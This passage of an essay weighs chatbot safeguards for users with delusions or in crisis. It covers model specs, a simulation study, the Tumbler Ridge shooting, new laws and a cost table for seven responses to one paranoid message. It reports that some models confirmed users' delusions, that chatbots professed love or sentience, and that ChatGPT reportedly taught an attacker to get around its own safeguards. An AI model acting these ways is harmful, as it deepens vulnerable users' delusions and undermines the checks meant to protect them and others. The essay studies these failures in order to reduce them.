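The previous version addressed mental illness specifically. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) barred the assistant from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, and placed the rule at "root" level, where neither developers nor users can turn it off. The assistant should affirm the user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. In conversations about mental health, it should not diagnose, recommend particular treatments, or "change or quit the conversation". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes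 OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on another root-level addition, a section about respecting users' real-world ties, which seems to fit the bereaved man's case.

One of the worked examples resembles the student's case. A user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep and are getting closer to "universal truths", then asks for the cheapest next-day flight to Iceland. The model reply mentions the lost sleep, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a trusted person, but it doesn't give any flights. That goes further than suggesting the user wait, and an excited but healthy tourist would have good reason to be annoyed.

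In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. The Iceland example has the same weakness. A message that mentioned one bad night and a flight next month would be a better test.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may later be glad that it took an interest in the other people in their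 life. This approach handles unusual cases better than a list of symptoms does, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a reply complied.

### Safeguards that apply to every user

Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may make delusions more severe by increasing both conviction (how firmly someone holds the belief) and preoccupation (how much it occupies their thoughts). Universal safeguards divide fairly well between the two. Making chatbots agree less with users should limit conviction, and shortening sessions should limit preoccupation.

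Companies can reduce sycophancy by penalising agreement during training and testing for it before release. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, help show which kind of agreement matters. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users with delusions, and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations with other models. The user's distress rose until it included thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence. In a second set of conversations, the same users had equal distress but no delusions.

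GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusional ideas in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. When researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress, the models recognised it almost as often in users with a delusion as in users without one, but some then failed to act on it. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, the small model OLMo-3-7B pointed users towards help in 37.2% of replies to those without a delusion and 8.3% of replies to those with one.

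In the delusional conversations, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44), but in the others they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer offers of help in both. Agreement about the facts, rather than warmth, therefore distinguished the delusional conversations. A model can tell someone that being watched sounds frightening without accepting that anyone is watching. This takes some skill, since Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided going along with the delusions partly by being more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5 was.

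Most people would lose nothing if chatbots were banned from claiming to be conscious or to love the user. Moore and colleagues list affectionate language and misconceptions about AI sentience among the hallmarks of the conversations that went wrong. A ban might not have prevented the harm, though, because lonely or deluded users may have prompted the chatbots to talk this way. OpenAI gives an example of how a model could respond instead. When a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people, the model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The company estimates that its October 2025 update cut ChatGPT's poor replies about emotional reliance by around 80%, but this figure doesn't measure whether anyone became less reliant on ChatGPT.

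A rule against endorsing ungrounded beliefs limits what a chatbot can say. In a simulated conversation that Shimgekar and colleagues published, a user describes a figure called Mira, and the chatbot replies that she feels like someone who has been real all along. Later it tells the user that the story reads like something they have already lived. A novelist doesn't need either compliment. The chatbot can admire a character and still treat her as invented, so the rule does little to limit its help with fiction.

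Break reminders are meant to reduce preoccupation. OpenAI added gentle ones for long ChatGPT sessions but didn't say in its announcement how many people then stopped. The idea is sensible, since Ms. A lost a night's sleep to ChatGPT. But a reminder that users can dismiss with one click will have the least effect on the people who need it most. Two hours of use at four in the morning also calls for a different reminder than two hours at noon, and an assistant needs only access to the time to tell them apart.

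A stronger measure is to limit long conversations or restart them. In February 2023 Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five turns after long ones had produced strange and hostile replies, but it began raising the cap within days. The evidence for some limit has since improved, because models' replies to people in danger get worse as conversations grow. Mehta and colleagues call a chatbot's consistency with itself a "double-edged sword". It keeps a long discussion of a tax return coherent, but it also carries early mistakes forward. Restarting the conversation would remove the bad replies that the model is imitating.

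However, the new conversation has to be really new, and an assistant's memory can carry material from one chat to the next. Aquilina and colleagues found that having the smaller models summarise a conversation before each reply made them less likely to direct the user to help. Those models still had the full conversation, so the result doesn't show what a summary alone would do. Still, a restart may not help much if it begins with an account of the user's cosmic mission. But starting without any memory could hurt the bereaved man, who would have to explain again that his wife is dead. A company could keep the facts he has shared and drop the chatbot's past opinions.

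### A standing instruction or a check on each message

Aquilina and colleagues also compared a universal safeguard with several targeted ones on the four open models, since the two commercial models had little room to improve. The universal safeguard was a fixed safety instruction. With the targeted ones, the model did extra work before each reply, such as judging whether the user was distressed or deluded, or writing itself advice on how to respond. The odds ratios below compare models with each safeguard to models with only a minimal instruction.

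| What the model had or did before replying | Odds of directing the user to help | Confirming delusions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed safety instruction | 1.71 | Possibly less |
| Judged the user's distress | 1.88 | No clear change |
| Judged whether the user was deluded, then wrote itself advice | 1.91 | Less |
| Wrote itself advice, with no judgement | 0.81 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Summarised the conversation | 0.61 | Possibly more |

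The intuitive approach, judging the user's distress, made the models much less likely to enable harm when the user had no delusion (odds ratio 0.36). When the user had a delusion, the odds ratio was about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), which is almost no improvement. The models detected the user's distress but still treated the delusion as true.

Only the check for delusions, combined with advice, clearly reduced how often models confirmed delusions. But the check was unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 62% of the messages that contained no delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of those that did. The fixed instruction had nearly the same effect on offers of help as the check with advice, and it didn't require the model to judge any user. The results therefore support starting with a good instruction for everyone and adding a check only where a model can perform it well. However, the users were simulated and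 reacted to what each model wrote, so the versions were tested in somewhat different conversations.

### Safeguards for flagged users, from mild to severe

The mildest targeted safeguard is a change of tone, in which the assistant becomes plainer, asks more questions and stops building on the user's ideas. The running score of delusional language had this effect in simulations. A wrongly flagged user gets a duller conversation and may never notice.

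Offering a crisis line is more noticeable. OpenAI has expanded access to hotlines in ChatGPT, and in its October 2025 announcement it reported how well the model's replies follow the company's guidelines, but not how many users called. A referral can help if the chatbot does more than display a number. In a randomised trial on the support app Koko, published in 2019, people were more likely to say they had used a crisis service if the app had first addressed their reasons for not calling. The people in that trial had signs of being in crisis, so it is weak evidence about how a referral affects someone who mentions a past depression in passing.

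Switching the conversation to another model can help only if the other model is better. In the DelusionEval replays, larger models and those using extra reasoning were not always better. The new model also receives the conversation so far, including any replies in which the old one agreed with the delusion.

Ending a chat stops helpful replies as well as harmful ones. When Sterna and colleagues sent the last message from a fictional man who was becoming psychotic, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering. Anthropic had introduced this ability in August 2025, mainly for persistent abuse, and instructed its models not to use it if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ruled out ending the conversation in any discussion of mental health. OpenAI's rule seems better for a person whose delusions already involve AI, because he could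 easily take the silence as proof that somebody had intervened, and he can immediately open a new chat anyway.

A human reviewer can recognise a joke or a film script, but human review also means that a stranger reads what the user thought was private. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations about harming other people to trained reviewers, who could involve the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not report cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

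Alerting a trusted contact means telling someone outside the company about the user. This is less intrusive than calling the police because the user chose the contact in advance, but the choice may be a bad one months later. The user may have developed a delusion that the contact wants to harm them, or the contact may be the reason the user is afraid.

### The duty to protect

Therapists have had to consider warning outsiders since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly held Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

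In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, so the duty is broader than its common name, the "duty to warn", suggests. The psychologist in the case had told the police, but that wasn't enough.

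A therapist has a few dozen patients, knows their names and can ask them to come back tomorrow, whereas an assistant may have hundreds of millions of users. Suppose it has 800 million, and one in a million is planning serious violence. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would find 720 of those 800 people and wrongly flag about 80,000 others. If reviewers then kept 80% of the true cases and dismissed 99% of the false ones, the police would hear about 576 dangerous people and 800 harmless ones. Human review would make the referrals far more accurate, but more than half of the people referred would still be harmless.

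OpenAI faced this decision before a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, because of conversations about violence, and had banned it. The company had considered telling the police, but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The attacker later opened a second account.

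British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, despite Sam Altman's public apologies. OpenAI still says it didn't call the police because the conversations did not meet its threshold at the time.

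Days later an American journalist revealed some of the conversations. He found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards, and he was still seeking answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). She has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

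Public debate has mostly been about whether OpenAI should have called the police. The question is fair, because eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and a threshold that requires imminent danger will miss anyone who plans slowly. But a lower threshold would send the police to many more people who were writing thrillers or venting about a boss. If the journalist's account is right, a universal safeguard had already failed. An assistant that teaches a user to evade its rules leaves reviewers less to detect and weakens every later safeguard. Banning the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer follow that conversation, and it didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

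### What the law now asks

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires safeguards for all users. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs, so it may apply to some general-purpose assistants as well as to companion apps. A chatbot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human must disclose that it is AI. Its operator must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

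From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will rise if more users are in danger, but also if the chatbot shows a hotline to everyone who mentions a bad week. A count of the people who then contacted a service would be more useful, though harder to collect without tracking them.

China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive duties in draft rules on human-like chatbots, published in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, the provider would have a human take over the conversation and then contact a guardian or emergency contact. Assessing every user this way would catch the bereaved man's slow withdrawal, but it would also require the kind of profiling that European data protection law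 makes difficult.

American states are testing older laws on AI assistants. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company separately in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

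OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that it wants policies that cover the whole AI industry, not one company. It pointed to its break reminders, its work with outside experts and the extra safeguards in the teen version, and said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but a small number could still be spending all night on it.

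Coordinated suits can change an industry before any court rules. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Plaintiffs in private suits over delusions have to show what ChatGPT did to a particular person. The states' cases are about how OpenAI treats and informs its customers, so they may depend less on proving that a chatbot made anyone ill.

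### One message, seven possible responses

Suppose someone writes to an assistant late one evening to say that the neighbours have hidden a microphone in the kettle and keep repeating things the writer said in the kitchen. The writer also mentions having hardly slept since Sunday, and asks how to make the neighbours stop.

The sender may be developing psychosis, or she may be the novelist trying out a line for her narrator, or a woman whose former partner really has hidden a microphone in her home. The table shows how each safeguard could harm a sender who is not ill. C is the size of that harm, B is the average benefit to a sender who is ill, and the last column gives C / (B + C), the chance of illness above which the safeguard does more good than harm. The numbers are invented.

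| Response | What a false flag costs | C | B | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer tone and a question about sleep | A moment's irritation | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Crisis line | She feels that the assistant has stopped listening | 10 | 300 | 3.2% |
| Switch to another model | She loses the model she chose, and some trust in the product | 15 | 200 | 7% |
| End the chat | She loses help when she asked for it | 100 | 100 | 50% |
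| Human review | A stranger reads about her home and her fears | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Trusted contact | A friend thinks she is ill, or her former partner learns what she suspects | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Police | A frightening visit, and perhaps a record of it | 2,000 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The assistant should begin the same way whoever has written. It can say that being overheard at home would frighten anyone, and that it can't tell from a message whether there is a microphone. Then it can ask the user what she heard the neighbours repeat and how she has been sleeping. The novelist will explain that it's for a book. If the woman with the former partner mentions him, she needs advice about domestic abuse and hidden devices, and a remark about stress and symptoms would be a serious mistake.

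If she answers that the neighbours can also hear her thoughts, she is much more likely to be ill. The assistant still shouldn't argue with her about the kettle. It can say plainly that neighbours can't hear thoughts, suggest that she spend the night with someone she trusts, and offer to help her describe the last few days to a doctor. At this point it also makes sense to give her the number of a crisis line and to switch the conversation to a better model if the company has one.

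Suppose the company has found that one in four people who send such a message is ill. On these numbers, human review would be justified, but ending the chat or alerting a contact would not. Ending the chat requires a higher chance of illness than review does because it does so little to help someone who is ill. The police row has no threshold because she has threatened nobody, and a patrol car outside could convince her that the neighbours had called the police.

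That changes if she writes that she is going next door tonight to make them pay. Identifiable people are now in danger, as in the Tarasoff case, and a visit could save a life. The assistant should try to slow her down and keep her talking while a reviewer immediately reads the conversation. If the reviewer finds the threat credible, the company should call the police and tell them that she may be ill and frightened, so they can send someone trained for that. If the user is actually the novelist and the threat is her narrator's, the company will have sent police to her home because nobody asked whether she was writing a book.
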